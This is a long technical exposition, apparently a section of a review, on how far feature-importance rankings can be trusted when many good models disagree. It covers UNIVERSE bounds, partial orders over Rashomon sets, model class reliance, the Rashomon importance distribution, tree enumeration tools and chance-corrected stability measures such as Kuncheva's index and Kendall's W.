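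A missing variable can also hide a feature's importance. In another example from Donnelly and colleagues, x₁, x₂, x₃ and u are independent coin flips with values of 0 or 1. If u is 0, the outcome is 1 exactly when x₁ and x₂ differ. If u is 1, the outcome is 1 exactly when x₁ and x₃ differ.

Without u, the highest possible accuracy is 75%. A model can reach it by comparing x₁ with x₂ or by comparing x₁ with x₃, so removing either x₂ or x₃ does not lower accuracy, and both have a LOCO of zero. With u in the data, a model can be right every time. Removing either x₂ or x₃ lowers its accuracy to 75%, so both have a LOCO of 25 percentage points.

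### How UNIVERSE bounds the effect

Donnelly and colleagues developed UNIVERSE, a method that calculates a range for a feature's importance when variables may be missing. It starts from the ideal model that uses both the observed and the missing variables. Holding the missing variables at fixed values turns this model into a submodel of the observed features alone. The coin-flip example has two such submodels, one for each value of u.

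The method then works as follows:

1. The analyst chooses an upper limit for the error that any of these submodels would have across the whole population.
2. An algorithm finds all models of the chosen type with an error up to this limit, plus an allowance for sampling error and for the penalty on complex models. With high probability, this Rashomon set contains all the submodels.
3. The analyst calculates the feature's importance in each model and takes the lowest and highest values.
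4. The analyst widens this range by α, for error in estimating importance, and by τ, for differences in importance between groups with different values of the missing variables.

The result is

lowest importance − τ − α ≤ true importance ≤ highest importance + τ + α

Donnelly and colleagues tested the method on data about criminal reoffending, university dropout, credit and wine. They kept the real features but generated new outcomes from two small decision trees. A hidden variable determined which tree applied to each case. The ranges contained the true importance more often than the target of 80%, at sample sizes from 100 to 500,000. However, the tests used the correct error limit and τ, which an analyst would have to guess in practice.

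In the real credit data, the best decision tree has an error of 29%, and all near-optimal trees rely on the external risk estimate. But if the analyst allows submodels with an error of 32%, the range of its importance includes zero, even with τ set to zero. The unanimous support for this feature therefore depends on the assumption that the data include every important variable, but income, for example, is missing.

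Donnelly and colleagues conclude that other features could easily replace the risk estimate. That goes further than their calculation, which shows only that the data can't rule out such a replacement. Someone would still have to find a suitable feature and measure it.

The method needs a complete Rashomon set, which is hard to compute for anything larger than small decision trees or similar models. It accounts for missing variables but not other shared errors, such as wrongly recorded outcomes.

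### What agreement rules out

If models with different algorithms and random seeds all rank a feature highly, its rank is unlikely to be a quirk of one model. A real dataset on cervical cancer in *WISCA* shows why this is useful to know. The nearest-neighbour model, the support vector machine and the neural network gave high importance to the sample's identification number. The logistic regression and the two tree ensembles clearly relied on the Schiller test, in which a doctor applies iodine to the cervix to reveal abnormal cells. An analyst who had trained only one of the first three models might not have known that other models could do without the identification number.

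Agreement does not rule out a bias that all the models share. In data on bicycle rentals, four of the six models relied most on the number of rentals by registered users, and the other two on the number by casual users. The models had to predict total rentals, which is the sum of these two numbers, so all six were using part of the answer. A reader could have found this problem in the column descriptions, but not by training more models on the same table.

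## What can be said that all good models support?

Averages and vote counts rank or tie every pair of features, even when good models disagree about the pair. An analyst can instead report only what all the good models support, or show how widely those models differ. Several methods do this for a whole Rashomon set, which contains every model of a given class with an error below a threshold.

### Partial orders

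Laberge and colleagues rank one feature above another only if every model in the Rashomon set R does so. For a single prediction, feature i ranks above feature j if

|φᵢ(h)| ≥ |φⱼ(h)| for every model h in R

where φᵢ(h) is the attribution of feature i in model h, such as its SHAP value. The result is a partial order, in which some pairs of features have an order and others have none. The models must also agree on whether the prediction is above or below average, and on the sign of each attribution. A feature that raises the prediction in one good model and lowers it in another drops out.

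The earlier example with five neural networks shows how this differs from averaging. The formula for the outcome was

y = −8 cos(x₁ − x₂) cos(x₁ + x₂) + 1.5x₃ + noise

The formula is symmetric in x₁ and x₂, and x₄ has no effect. The table below is for the same case as before, in which x₁ and x₂ should be equally important. Ordinal consensus measures how consistently the networks rank a feature, on a scale from 0 to 1.

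| Feature | SHAP value in the averaged model | Mean rank | Ordinal consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ | 4.65 | 1.2 | 0.87 |
| x₁ | 3.90 | 1.8 | 0.87 |
| x₃ | 2.23 | 3.0 | 1.00 |
| x₄ | −0.15 | 4.0 | 1.00 |

The second most accurate network ranks x₁ above x₂, even though both averages put x₂ first and a consensus of 0.87 makes that ranking look reliable. The partial order therefore places x₁ and x₂ above x₃ but does not rank them against each other. It omits x₄ because the sign of its attribution differs across the networks.

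Laberge and colleagues proved that a partial order, which ranks one feature above another only when all good models agree, never conflicts with the mean ranks or the averaged model's SHAP values, provided that all the averaged models belong to the Rashomon set. Any further rankings that the averages add are ones on which some good models disagree.

Five networks are still a small sample. If each one ordered x₁ and x₂ at random, all five would agree with probability 1/16, and the partial order would then rank one feature above the other even though they are equally important.

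### Checking every model without listing them

For some model classes, an analyst can check whether a statement holds across the whole Rashomon set by finding the good model that comes closest to violating it. If that model satisfies the statement, all the others do too.

For linear and additive models with squared error, this search has an exact solution. The coefficients of all the good models form an ellipsoid around those of the best model, so the difference between two attributions ranges over

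difference in the best model ± c · √(ε − lowest possible error)

where ε is the error threshold and c depends on the data and the pair of features. Suppose the difference is 6 in the best model and c is 3. If the threshold is 1 above the lowest error, the difference ranges from 3 to 9, and all good models agree on the order. At 4 above, it ranges from 0 to 12. Any higher threshold admits a model that reverses the order. Raising the threshold can only remove orders from a partial order and never adds any.

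For random forests, Laberge and colleagues train 1,000 trees and consider every forest made of at least m of them. A forest's attribution is the mean of its trees' attributions, so the minimum across these forests is the mean of the m lowest tree attributions. If four trees have attributions of 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and −0.05, the minimum for forests of at least two trees is 0.025, so all of these forests have positive attributions. A higher error threshold allows smaller forests. Once it allows single trees, the minimum falls to −0.05 and the attributions no longer all have the same sign.

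### Partial orders for census incomes

Laberge and colleagues used this method on census data from 48,842 people to explain predictions of who earned more than $50,000 a year. They accepted an error of up to 17%, about three percentage points above the best forest's. Every forest of at least 798 trees was guaranteed to meet this limit.

With 12 features, a single model supports 78 statements about each person: 12 about whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction, and 66 about which of two features matters more. On average, 54% of these, or about 42, held in all the forests. For one person with a predicted probability between 0.76 and 0.86, every forest ranked years of education first and being married second. Age, occupation and weekly working hours came next, but their order varied between forests. For another person, self-employment lowered the prediction in the average forest but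 raised it in some of the others, so it was excluded.

Laberge and colleagues call their set of forests a conservative estimate of the Rashomon set because it contains only forests that are certain to be good enough. But leaving out other good forests makes unanimity easier to reach. Any two of the forests also share at least 596 trees, which limits how much they can disagree. In the study's favour, four further sets of 1,000 trees gave nearly the same relation between the error limit and the number of statements on which all the forests agreed.

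### Should one model have a veto?

If 999 good models agree on the order of two features and one disagrees, the partial order leaves the pair unranked. An analyst might find this too strict and prefer to require 90% agreement.

Laberge and colleagues require all the models to agree, partly because a lower requirement can produce inconsistent results. If 90% of the models rank A above B and 90% rank B above C, as few as 80% may rank A above C. A diagram that required 90% agreement would then put A above B and B above C but leave A and C unranked relative to each other. With ten features, the 90% rule can even produce a cycle.

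Their other reason is that the model that disagrees is good by the analyst's own standard. If it were worse than the rest, a slightly lower error threshold would exclude it. In the example with five networks, a threshold low enough to exclude that model would also exclude three of the four networks that disagree with it.

This argument depends on a sensible threshold, and Laberge and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear rule for choosing one. They plot the share of statements that all the models agree on against the threshold and look for a bend in the curve, where raising the threshold slightly wouldn't remove many statements. For a dataset of 1,446 house sales, they allowed an extra error of $200, which is small compared with prices of $50,000 to $500,000. Yet the models' predictions for the cheapest house ranged from $40,000 to $83,000, and the models disagreed on whether having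 no garage lowered its predicted price.

When an analyst can train only a sample of the good models, a larger sample is more likely to include one that reverses the order of two features. If 1% of all good models reverse it, a random sample of ten will include none of them about 90% of the time, while a sample of 300 will include none only about 5% of the time. Unanimity among ten models is therefore much weaker evidence than unanimity among 300.

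### Model class reliance

A partial order doesn't show how important a feature is. Fisher and colleagues proposed reporting a range, which they call model class reliance:

model class reliance of j = [ lowest importance of j in R, highest importance of j in R ]

Permutation importance is a ratio here. Every good model relies on the feature if the lowest value among them is well above 1, and none relies on it much if the highest value is near 1.

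Fisher and colleagues' main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending for American courts. Its formula is secret, so they trained models to imitate its violent-crime scores for 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida. They accepted models whose error was up to about 10% higher than a reference model's.

| Features shuffled together | Reference model | Range over good models | 95% confidence interval for the range |
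|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Age, prior offences and felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

A model can imitate the scores well without using race or sex, and shuffling these two features raises a good model's error by at most 56%. Every good model relies more on the other three features than any good model relies on race and sex. But the confidence intervals overlap slightly, so this comparison is less certain than the ranges alone suggest.

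Applying the ranges to COMPAS itself requires the further assumption that at least one of the good imitations relies on each group of features as much as COMPAS does. The split between the feature groups is also imperfect. Prior offences can partly stand in for race, since arrest rates differ between racial groups.

Laberge and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared two defendants, a 22-year-old Black man with a COMPAS score of 6 and a 54-year-old white man with a score of 3. In their best imitation of COMPAS, race accounted for part of the difference, but it had the opposite sign in some models with a loss up to 2% higher. Age was the most important feature in all the models within that limit.

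This caution makes the ranges wide. Fisher and colleagues simulated outcomes that were not quite linear and fitted linear models to them. Their intervals contained the true importance at least 95% of the time up to a moderate degree of nonlinearity. Ordinary bootstrap intervals had begun to fail by that point. But Fisher and colleagues' intervals were two to four times as wide, and both methods failed when the nonlinearity was stronger. The ranges also make no allowance for missing variables, unlike the UNIVERSE ranges of Donnelly and colleagues.

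### Variable importance clouds

Separate ranges can hide how features substitute for each other. Suppose two features are exact copies and every good model gives them non-negative weights that add up to 1. The permutation importance of each copy, measured as a difference in squared error, ranges from 0 to 2. The ranges alone make it seem that a good model could ignore both copies at once, but the weights require it to use at least one.

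Dong and Rudin's variable importance cloud avoids this problem by keeping each model's scores together. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes it as the joint set of importance values for all models in the Rashomon set. Each model is a point with one coordinate per feature. For the two copies, the cloud is a curve from (2, 0) through (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 2). The curve never reaches (0, 0), so every good model relies on at least one of the copies.

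The four credit models that Rudin and colleagues compared form a very small cloud. In three of them, the external risk estimate and revolving debt look like substitutes, because models that rely less on one rely more on the other. In the additive risk model, however, scrambling these variables raises the loss by only 1% and 0%, respectively, so a good model can almost do without both.

A cloud with many features is hard to read. Dong and Rudin plot two features at a time, but covering every pair of the 23 features in the credit data would take 253 plots.

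### The Rashomon importance distribution

Ranges and clouds also depend on the data sample. Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2023), in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, drew 500 bootstrap samples from an artificial dataset of 124 cases. The number of good decision trees varied between samples, from ten to more than 10,000. In one sample, the importance of a relevant feature ranged from −0.1 to 0.33, so some good trees did not rely on it. In another, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, so every good tree relied on it.

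Their method combines the good models from all the samples into one distribution per feature:

RIDⱼ(k) = average over samples of [ number of good models in which j has an importance of at most k / number of good models ]

The calculation has four steps:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample of the data.
2. Find all the good models for that sample.
3. Calculate the feature's importance in each model, and the share of models in which it is at most k.
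4. Repeat this for many samples and average the shares.

Suppose three samples have 10, 100 and 1,000 good models, and the feature has an importance of zero in 5, 20 and none of them. The shares are 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which average to 0.23. This average is RIDⱼ(0), so the probability that the feature's importance is above zero is 77%. Pooling all 1,110 models would give 98%, because 1,000 of them come from the third sample.

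Donnelly and colleagues tested the method with sparse decision trees (trees with few leaves) on data from four known formulas, with 28 features in total. It separated all the relevant features from the irrelevant ones, but so did four of the other methods, including the importance cloud and a random forest's permutation importance. The test was fairly easy because it divided each ranking using the known number of irrelevant features.

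In a harder test, each method's interval from one dataset was checked against the true formula's permutation importance in 500 new datasets. The new method's intervals contained that value 95% of the time. Each of the other methods had at least one feature for which its interval almost always missed the value. The new method's intervals also changed less between independent datasets. On noisy data, their median overlap (the length two intervals share, divided by the length they cover together) was 0.69, compared with less than 0.55 for model class reliance and for clouds.

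The proof that the distribution approaches the true importance assumes that models with nearly the same errors as the true formula also have nearly the same importance scores. An exact copy of a feature violates this assumption, because a model that uses only the copy predicts as well as the true formula but gives the original feature an importance of zero.

### A gene linked to HIV

Donnelly and colleagues then looked for genes that predict how active HIV is inside infected cells. They used 14,614 cells from two donors and the 100 features that individually predicted activity best. Half of the cells had high HIV activity. They drew 738 bootstrap samples, enough to estimate each probability to within 0.05 with 95% confidence.

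LINC00486 ranked first, with a 78.4% probability that its importance was above zero. No earlier study had linked this gene to HIV, but a link is plausible because the gene can activate NF-κB, a protein complex that regulates HIV. Three other genes in the top ten had known links to the virus.

Model class reliance would have missed LINC00486, because the gene's importance range included zero in 96.2% of the samples, meaning that at least one good tree in each of those samples did not rely on it. Donnelly and colleagues present finding the gene as an advantage of their method, which it is for choosing which genes to study next. But they also describe the result as strong evidence that the gene is necessary for good models, and the 96.2% figure contradicts that.

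The 78.4% also depends on how the method counts trees. Each good tree in a sample has equal weight, so many slight variations of one tree together count for more than a single tree with a different structure. The figure is the average share of good trees that rely on the gene, not the probability that the gene affects HIV.

### Listing all the good decision trees

Computing the distribution requires a full list of the good models, which is hard to produce even for small decision trees. With 20 yes-or-no features and at most four splits in a row, there are about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ possible trees. In 2022, a program called TreeFARMS became the first that could list all the good trees, by ruling out large groups of trees without building each one.

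*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) made this up to 100 times faster. Its program, SORTD, lists the trees from best to worst, so an analyst who stops early still has the best ones.

They also tested how many trees are needed to rank the features. They measured a feature's importance by how much the best trees' scores worsened when it was unavailable. For a single best tree, this is a form of LOCO. They drew 20 bootstrap samples from each of 29 datasets and compared the rankings with those from the best 10,000 trees.

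| Trees used | Datasets with a top-five Jaccard similarity of at least 0.8 | Datasets with a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of at least 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Best tree only | 19 of 29 | 5 of 29 |
| Best 100 trees | 26 of 29 | 17 of 29 |

An average similarity of 0.8 would result if 40% of the samples gave identical top fives and the rest differed by one feature. A τ of 0.7 means 85% of the pairs are in the same order. So the best 100 trees are usually enough to find the top five features, but often not to rank all of them.

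The best 10,000 trees may be a small part of the Rashomon set, which can exceed 10¹² trees with only ten features, so a claim that all 10,000 support may not hold for the whole set. SORTD also accepts only yes-or-no features, so it must split a numeric feature such as prior offences into conditions like "more than three". If one condition is unavailable, a tree can use a similar one, which lowers the importance of both.

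The choice of conditions can also make a feature seem less important than it is. If the useful cutoff for age is 52 but the only cutoffs listed are 30, 45 and 60, trees that use age will look worse than they should. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (*ArborEnum*, 2026) developed the first program that lists all good trees while using the order of a feature's values to search every cutoff efficiently. They found that a search limited to coarse conditions can miss important features and many good trees.

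For larger datasets, an approximate list of the good trees may be the only practical option. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that tests each possible split by quickly building a reasonably good tree below it, and discards the split if the result is too poor. On a dataset with 472 yes-or-no features, this took 35 seconds, compared with more than 34 hours for SORTD. On datasets where a complete list was available for comparison, the program found more than 98% of the good trees on average. The missing trees should hardly affect a distribution, but one of them could be the only tree that breaks an otherwise unanimous order.

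### Other kinds of model

Complete lists are no longer limited to trees and similar sets of rules. Liu and Lodi (2026), in *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches*, developed a method that finds every set of at most k features that can produce a good model. It works for linear and logistic regressions, among others. Breiman's regression with five of 30 variables is a problem of this kind. The method lists the sets rather than the models, because each set allows infinitely many slightly different coefficients. An analyst can then count how many sets contain a given feature.

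The table shows what is currently possible for each class of model.

| Model class | What an analyst can obtain |
|---|---|
| Linear or additive models with squared error | An exact description of the whole set, but no list, since it is infinite |
| Regressions with at most k features | All the sets of features that allow a good model |
| Small decision trees | A complete list for many datasets, and an approximate one for larger datasets |
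| Rule lists and rule sets | A complete list for small problems |
| Random forests | Limits on attributions for large forests drawn from a fixed collection of trees |
| Neural networks | A sample of good models |

*When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (2026) notes that training models on bootstrap samples can still give useful statistics for complex model classes, although it usually finds only part of the Rashomon set. A partial order based on the models found may include orderings that a missing model would contradict, and a range based on them can be too narrow but never too wide.

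## How is agreement between rankings measured, and how much comes from chance?

Studies of feature importance report agreement between models using overlap, Jaccard similarity, rank correlation and several other measures. These measures leave out different information, and some give high values even for random rankings.

### Measures for two lists or rankings

For two top-k lists that share r features, the usual measures are

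overlap = r / k

Jaccard similarity = r / (2k − r)

Two lists of ten that share seven features have an overlap of 0.70 and a Jaccard similarity of 0.54. For two complete rankings of p features, they are

Spearman correlation = 1 − 6 Σⱼ dⱼ² / (p(p² − 1))

Kendall's τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / number of pairs

where dⱼ is the difference between the two ranks of feature j. Both correlations treat the top and the bottom of a ranking alike, as an average rank does. *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (2025) notes that researchers usually care more about the top, and therefore also uses average overlap, the mean of the overlaps of the top-1, top-2 and longer lists up to k. Rank-biased overlap, which Webber, Moffat and Zobel proposed in 2010 for comparing search results, continues down the whole ranking with shrinking weights:

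rank-biased overlap = (1 − w) Σ_d w^(d−1) · (overlap of the top-d lists)

The analyst chooses w between 0 and 1, and a smaller w puts more weight on the top.

*A Stability Index for Feature Selection* (Kuncheva, 2007) gives an example of two runs that ranked ten features in the orders 9, 7, 2, 1, 3, 10, 8, 4, 5, 6 and 3, 7, 9, 10, 2, 4, 8, 6, 1, 5. The measures give very different values for this pair.

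| Measure | Value | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of the top three | 0.67 | Order within the lists, and all lower ranks |
| Jaccard similarity of the top three | 0.50 | The same |
| Average overlap to third place | 0.39 | All lower ranks |
| Rank-biased overlap, w = 0.5 | 0.29 | Nearly everything below the first few places |
| Rank-biased overlap, w = 0.9 | 0.75 | Little, but the lower ranks now raise the value |
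| Spearman correlation | 0.62 | Whether a change is at the top or the bottom |
| Kendall's τ | 0.47 | The same |

Like average ranks, all of these measures ignore the sizes of the importance scores.

### The chance level of a shared list

If two models rank p features at random, each feature in the first model's top k has a k/p chance of being in the second model's top k, so the two lists share k²/p features on average. Two random top-10 lists share an average of five features if p is 20, but only 0.35 if p is 284, the number of features in El Attar and colleagues' study of AI-generated text.

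Kuncheva's index subtracts this chance level and rescales the result so that identical lists still score 1:

Kuncheva's index = (r − k²/p) / (k − k²/p)

For seven shared features out of ten, this gives

(7 − 5) / (10 − 5) = 0.40 if p = 20

(7 − 0.35) / (10 − 0.35) = 0.69 if p = 284

The index is 0 on average for random lists, but a single pair can score higher by chance. With 20 features, two random lists of ten share seven or more about 9% of the time. With 284 features, the probability is less than one in a billion.

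Measures that are not corrected for chance can be misleading when the lists include nearly all the features. Two random lists of nine features out of ten have an average Jaccard similarity of 0.82. Hamming similarity, the share of all features that both lists include or both leave out, has a similar problem with short lists. Two lists of ten from 284 features score 0.93 even if they have no features in common.

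Kuncheva also used the index to decide whether to form a consensus at all. On each of ten datasets, she ran a selection algorithm ten times and compared a consensus based on summed ranks with the single run that had the lowest validation error. The consensus tended to do better on new data when the index was at least 0.5, and the single run tended to do better when it was lower. Eight of the ten datasets fitted this pattern. She called the experiment exploratory, and it used only one simple classifier.

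### Top features in gut microbiome data

Palmer, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Optimal Machine Learning Approaches for Human Gut Microbiome*, compared lists of the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 features. They used four datasets of gut microbes and metabolites, with 31 outcomes such as age, kidney failure and bowel disease. For each outcome they trained a random forest, XGBoost and an elastic net (a linear model with both ridge and lasso penalties). They analysed the data both with all features and after a statistical filter.

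The random forest, XGBoost and elastic net models had the same top metabolite in only three of about 60 analyses, and they never had the same top microbe. In lists of the top 5 to 50 features, the random forest and XGBoost shared about half of their microbes and often more than half of their metabolites. The elastic net usually shared less than a quarter of its metabolites with either of them.

How impressive these figures are depends on the number of features, which varied widely. The table gives k/p, the average overlap of two random lists. The first column is for a dataset after filtering, and the second is for the same dataset before filtering.

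| List size | 71 metabolites | 524 metabolites | 8,848 metabolites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| 5 | 7.0% | 1.0% | 0.06% |
| 10 | 14.1% | 1.9% | 0.11% |
| 20 | 28.2% | 3.8% | 0.23% |
| 50 | 70.4% | 9.5% | 0.57% |

If two lists of 20 metabolites share half their entries, their Kuncheva index is 0.50 when the lists are drawn from 8,848 metabolites and 0.30 when they are drawn from 71. Two lists of 50 drawn from 71 metabolites must share at least 29, or 58%. An overlap below 25% between lists of 50 must therefore come from the larger datasets or from a different way of counting.

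Palmer and colleagues report that filtering slightly increased agreement among all three models on metabolites for numerical outcomes. Some increase would occur by chance even if filtering did nothing to make the models more alike. Three random lists of 20 share 7.9% of their features when drawn from 71 metabolites, but only 0.1% when drawn from 524. This problem doesn't affect the large gap between the elastic net and the tree ensembles, because all three models ranked the same features.

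### Six measures of disagreement between explanations

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) based their measures on what practitioners mean by disagreement. In interviews, 21 of 25 data scientists said they had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. Almost all of them thought that scores from different methods could not be compared directly. They looked instead at which features came top, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the prediction.

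In their February 2022 paper, Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Four count features in two top-k lists and divide by k, and the other two compare the order of any set of features the user chooses. The paper compared explanation methods, but the formulas also work for comparing models. The last column gives the average for random rankings and random signs with five top features out of seven, as in the paper's main example.

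| Measure | What it counts | Chance level | With k = 5, p = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Features in both lists | k/p | 0.71 |
| Rank agreement | Features in both lists at the same rank | 1/p | 0.14 |
| Sign agreement | Features in both lists with the same sign | k/(2p) | 0.36 |
| Signed rank agreement | Features in both lists with the same rank and sign | 1/(2p) | 0.07 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation of the chosen features | 0 | 0 |
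| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs in the same order | 1/2 | 0.50 |

Krishna and colleagues applied six explanation methods to a neural network trained on COMPAS data. Feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement tended to be somewhat higher than the other measures, but they also have the highest chance levels. Feature agreement can't fall below 0.60 here, because two lists of five from seven features share at least three.

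They also found less rank agreement on credit data with 20 features than on COMPAS, and suggested that this was because more features allow more possible rankings. The rank agreement expected by chance does fall, from 0.14 on COMPAS to 0.05 on the credit data, so part of the difference would appear even if the methods were equally consistent on both datasets.

Correcting for chance can reverse which of two agreement scores is higher. On news texts, two gradient-based methods had a feature agreement of 0.61 for the top 11 words, which make up about a quarter of a typical text. Subtracting the chance level of 0.25 and rescaling gives 0.48. On COMPAS, sharing four of the five top features gives a feature agreement of 0.80, but only 0.30 after the same correction.

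### Many lists of different sizes

Kuncheva's index requires lists of equal length, but a lasso may select five features from one sample and 12 from the next. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, reviewed 15 stability measures and found that none had all five properties they considered desirable. These include a correction for chance, fixed bounds, and a value for lists of any size. They proposed a new measure that has all five:

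stability = 1 − [ (1/p) Σⱼ sⱼ² ] / [ (k̄/p)(1 − k̄/p) ]

sⱼ² = m/(m − 1) · qⱼ(1 − qⱼ)

Here m is the number of lists, k̄ is their average length and qⱼ is the share of lists that contain feature j. The variance sⱼ² is zero if all or none of the lists contain the feature. The denominator is the average variance that random lists of the same lengths would have.

Suppose 40 models select from ten features. Ten models select only A, ten select A and B, ten select A, B and C, and ten select A, B, C and D. The shares of models selecting A, B, C and D are 1, 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25, and the models select 2.5 features on average, or 0.25 of the ten. The sample variances add up to 0.641, or 0.0641 per feature, and the denominator is 0.25 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.1875. The stability is 1 − 0.0641/0.1875 = 0.66.

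If all lists have the same length, the measure equals the average of Kuncheva's index over all pairs. It also equals Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several raters, such as doctors sorting patients into two groups. Nogueira and colleagues could therefore use existing results for kappa to calculate a confidence interval, which runs from 0.61 to 0.71 in the example. They also adopted a scale for kappa on which values below 0.40 are poor and values above 0.75 are excellent. These cutoffs are conventions and do not indicate whether the selected features are correct.

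The interval assumes that the lists are independent draws from one selection procedure, so it is hard to apply to a hand-picked set of classifiers. The error bound of stability selection is also hard to apply to such a set.

### Why Kendall's W is not zero for random rankings

Kendall's W measures agreement among any number of complete rankings:

W = 12S / (m²(p³ − p))

To get S, the analyst adds up each feature's ranks over the m models, subtracts the average sum from each sum, squares the differences, and adds them up. If all models agree, the sums are as far apart as possible and W is 1. If every feature has the same sum, W is 0.

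Random rankings don't give every feature the same sum. A random rank has a variance of (p² − 1)/12, so the sum of m independent ranks has a variance of m(p² − 1)/12. Adding this up over the p features gives an average S of m(p³ − p)/12. Putting it into the formula gives

average W for random rankings = 1/m

Two models that order the features at random therefore have an average W of 0.50, and three have 0.33, whatever the number of features.

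The reason is that W includes each ranking's perfect correlation with itself. It is the average Spearman correlation over all m² pairs of rankings, and m of these pairs consist of a ranking and itself. Leaving them out gives

mean Spearman correlation = (mW − 1) / (m − 1)

Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown proved in *On the Use of Spearman's Rho to Measure the Stability of Feature Rankings* (2017) that the mean correlation between random rankings is 0 on average. But the right baseline in the electrospinning study was 0.600, because every model ranked concentration first.

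### Agreement in street scenes

Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) used W in *Rashomon in the Streets* to compare models that predict a car's next action from the positions and movements of objects around it. They trained 100 boosted-tree models and selected 32 of 116 graph neural networks, which process all the objects in a scene together. Every model in each set performed within 5% of the best one. For each scene, they ranked the features by SHAP value and calculated W across the models.

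| Models | Features | Mean W | Chance level 1/m | Mean Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 boosted-tree models | 42 | 0.32 | 0.010 | 0.31 |
| 32 graph neural networks | 45 | 0.07 | 0.031 | 0.04 |

Chance hardly affects W for the trees but accounts for nearly half of W for the networks. The networks' remaining agreement is weak but probably real. If m rankings of p features were random, m(p − 1)W would approximately follow a chi-squared distribution with p − 1 degrees of freedom. For 32 networks and 45 features, this statistic would average 44 and exceed 69 only 1% of the time. The networks' W of 0.07 gives a value of 99.

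Spieker and colleagues also report that the networks' mean W doubled to 0.14, with a maximum of 1.00, when they included only correct predictions. They take this maximum to mean that the networks sometimes agree perfectly. However, if each scene's W covers only the networks that were right about it, m is smaller and the chance level is higher. The chance level is 0.14 with seven networks, and W is always 1 when there is only one network. The doubling may therefore not reflect greater agreement.

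Their results for top-k lists have a similar problem. They measured agreement with a kappa and cited a version that sets chance agreement at one half, whatever the length of the list. With that version, random lists of k out of p features have an average kappa of (1 − 2k/p)², because features missing from both lists count as agreement. For 45 features, this average is 0.91 with k = 1, 0.31 with k = 10 and 0.01 with k = 20. The networks' kappa declined as k grew, but if the study used this version, the kappa for random rankings would also decline.

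### Agreement and error

High agreement doesn't guarantee an accurate consensus. In 2017, Nogueira and colleagues proved that, for any true ranking,

error of the mean ranks = average error of the rankings − (1 − W)(p² − 1)/12

where the error is the mean squared difference from the true ranks. If two sets of rankings have the same average error, the set with less agreement has the more accurate mean ranks, because more of its errors cancel.

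They illustrated the formula with artificial data on 20 features, ranking the features in 100 bootstrap samples of each dataset. With 30 cases, agreement between the rankings (W) was 0.505 and the mean ranks had an error of 29.5. With 50 cases, W rose to 0.622, but the error rose too, to 36.9. With 10,000 cases, W was 0.989 and the error was only 0.149. Averaging ranks, like averaging importance scores, does not remove errors that all the rankings share.

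### When a near-duplicate counts as a match

All the measures so far treat near-copies as different features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) trained 50 XGBoost models on breast cancer data with different seeds. The features for largest perimeter and largest area, which have a correlation of 0.98, swapped order in 48% of the pairs of models, close to the 50% expected by chance. Another pair of features, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, swapped in only 2%.

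Such swaps lower some measures more than others, depending on what each measure counts. The same paper simulated 20 features in four groups of five. With a correlation of 0.9 within groups, two features from the same group swapped order in 48% of model pairs, and two from different groups in less than 2%. Only 40 of the 190 feature pairs are within a group, so the average τ would be between 0.77 and 0.80. A top-k list whose boundary falls inside a group can change much more. *TangledFeatures* (2025) found that one selection method often kept different members of a set of redundant distances from run to run, which lowered its Kuncheva index.

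Bommert and Rahnenführer (2020), in *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features*, count such substitutes as matches. Their recommended measure works as follows:

1. Count the features that the two lists share.
2. Among the remaining features, count those in each list that have a similar counterpart in the other, for example with a correlation of at least 0.9. Add the smaller of the two counts.
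3. Repeat the first two steps for many pairs of random lists of the same lengths, and take the average as the chance level.
4. Subtract the chance level and rescale so that identical lists score 1.

Counting near-copies as matches can lower measured stability as well as raise it, because random lists also gain matches. Suppose a dataset has six features in three pairs of near-copies (A1 and A2, B1 and B2, C1 and C2). Two random lists of two features share 0.67 features on average if only exact matches count, and 1.09 if near-copies count too.

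| Two lists | Exact matches only | Near-copies count |
|---|---|---|
| A1, B1 and A2, B2 | −0.50 | 1.00 |
| A1, B1 and A1, C1 | 0.25 | −0.10 |

The first two lists contain the same information, so their score rises to the maximum. The other two share only one of two signals, slightly fewer than random lists would share, so their score falls.

Bommert and Rahnenführer compared seven measures of agreement on all 16,384 possible pairs of lists drawn from seven features. Four ways of counting substitutes gave almost identical results, while an adjusted Jaccard similarity with no correction for chance differed strongly from the rest. The correlation cutoff of 0.9 is still a choice, and any correlation just below it is ignored.

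Sechidis, Papangelou and colleagues (2019), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection in the Presence of Feature Correlations*, avoid a cutoff by extending the formula for lists of different sizes. Their measure adds the covariances between the selections of different features, weighted by how similar the features are. If a model always selects exactly one of two copies of a feature, the negative covariance cancels the variances, so the stability is 1.

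The covariance becomes positive if copies enter and leave the lists together. Hamer and Dupont show in *Robust Selection Stability Estimation in Correlated Spaces* (2021) that this can badly distort the result. In their example, two runs get half of their total importance from the same information, so the stability should be 0.50. A quarter of the total importance comes from a group of identical copies. The table gives the values for ten copies in a dataset with very many features.

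| Measure | Both runs select all ten copies | One run selects one copy, the other all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Nogueira and colleagues (2018), exact matches | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| Share of features with a match or a correlated counterpart | 0.85 | 0.67 |
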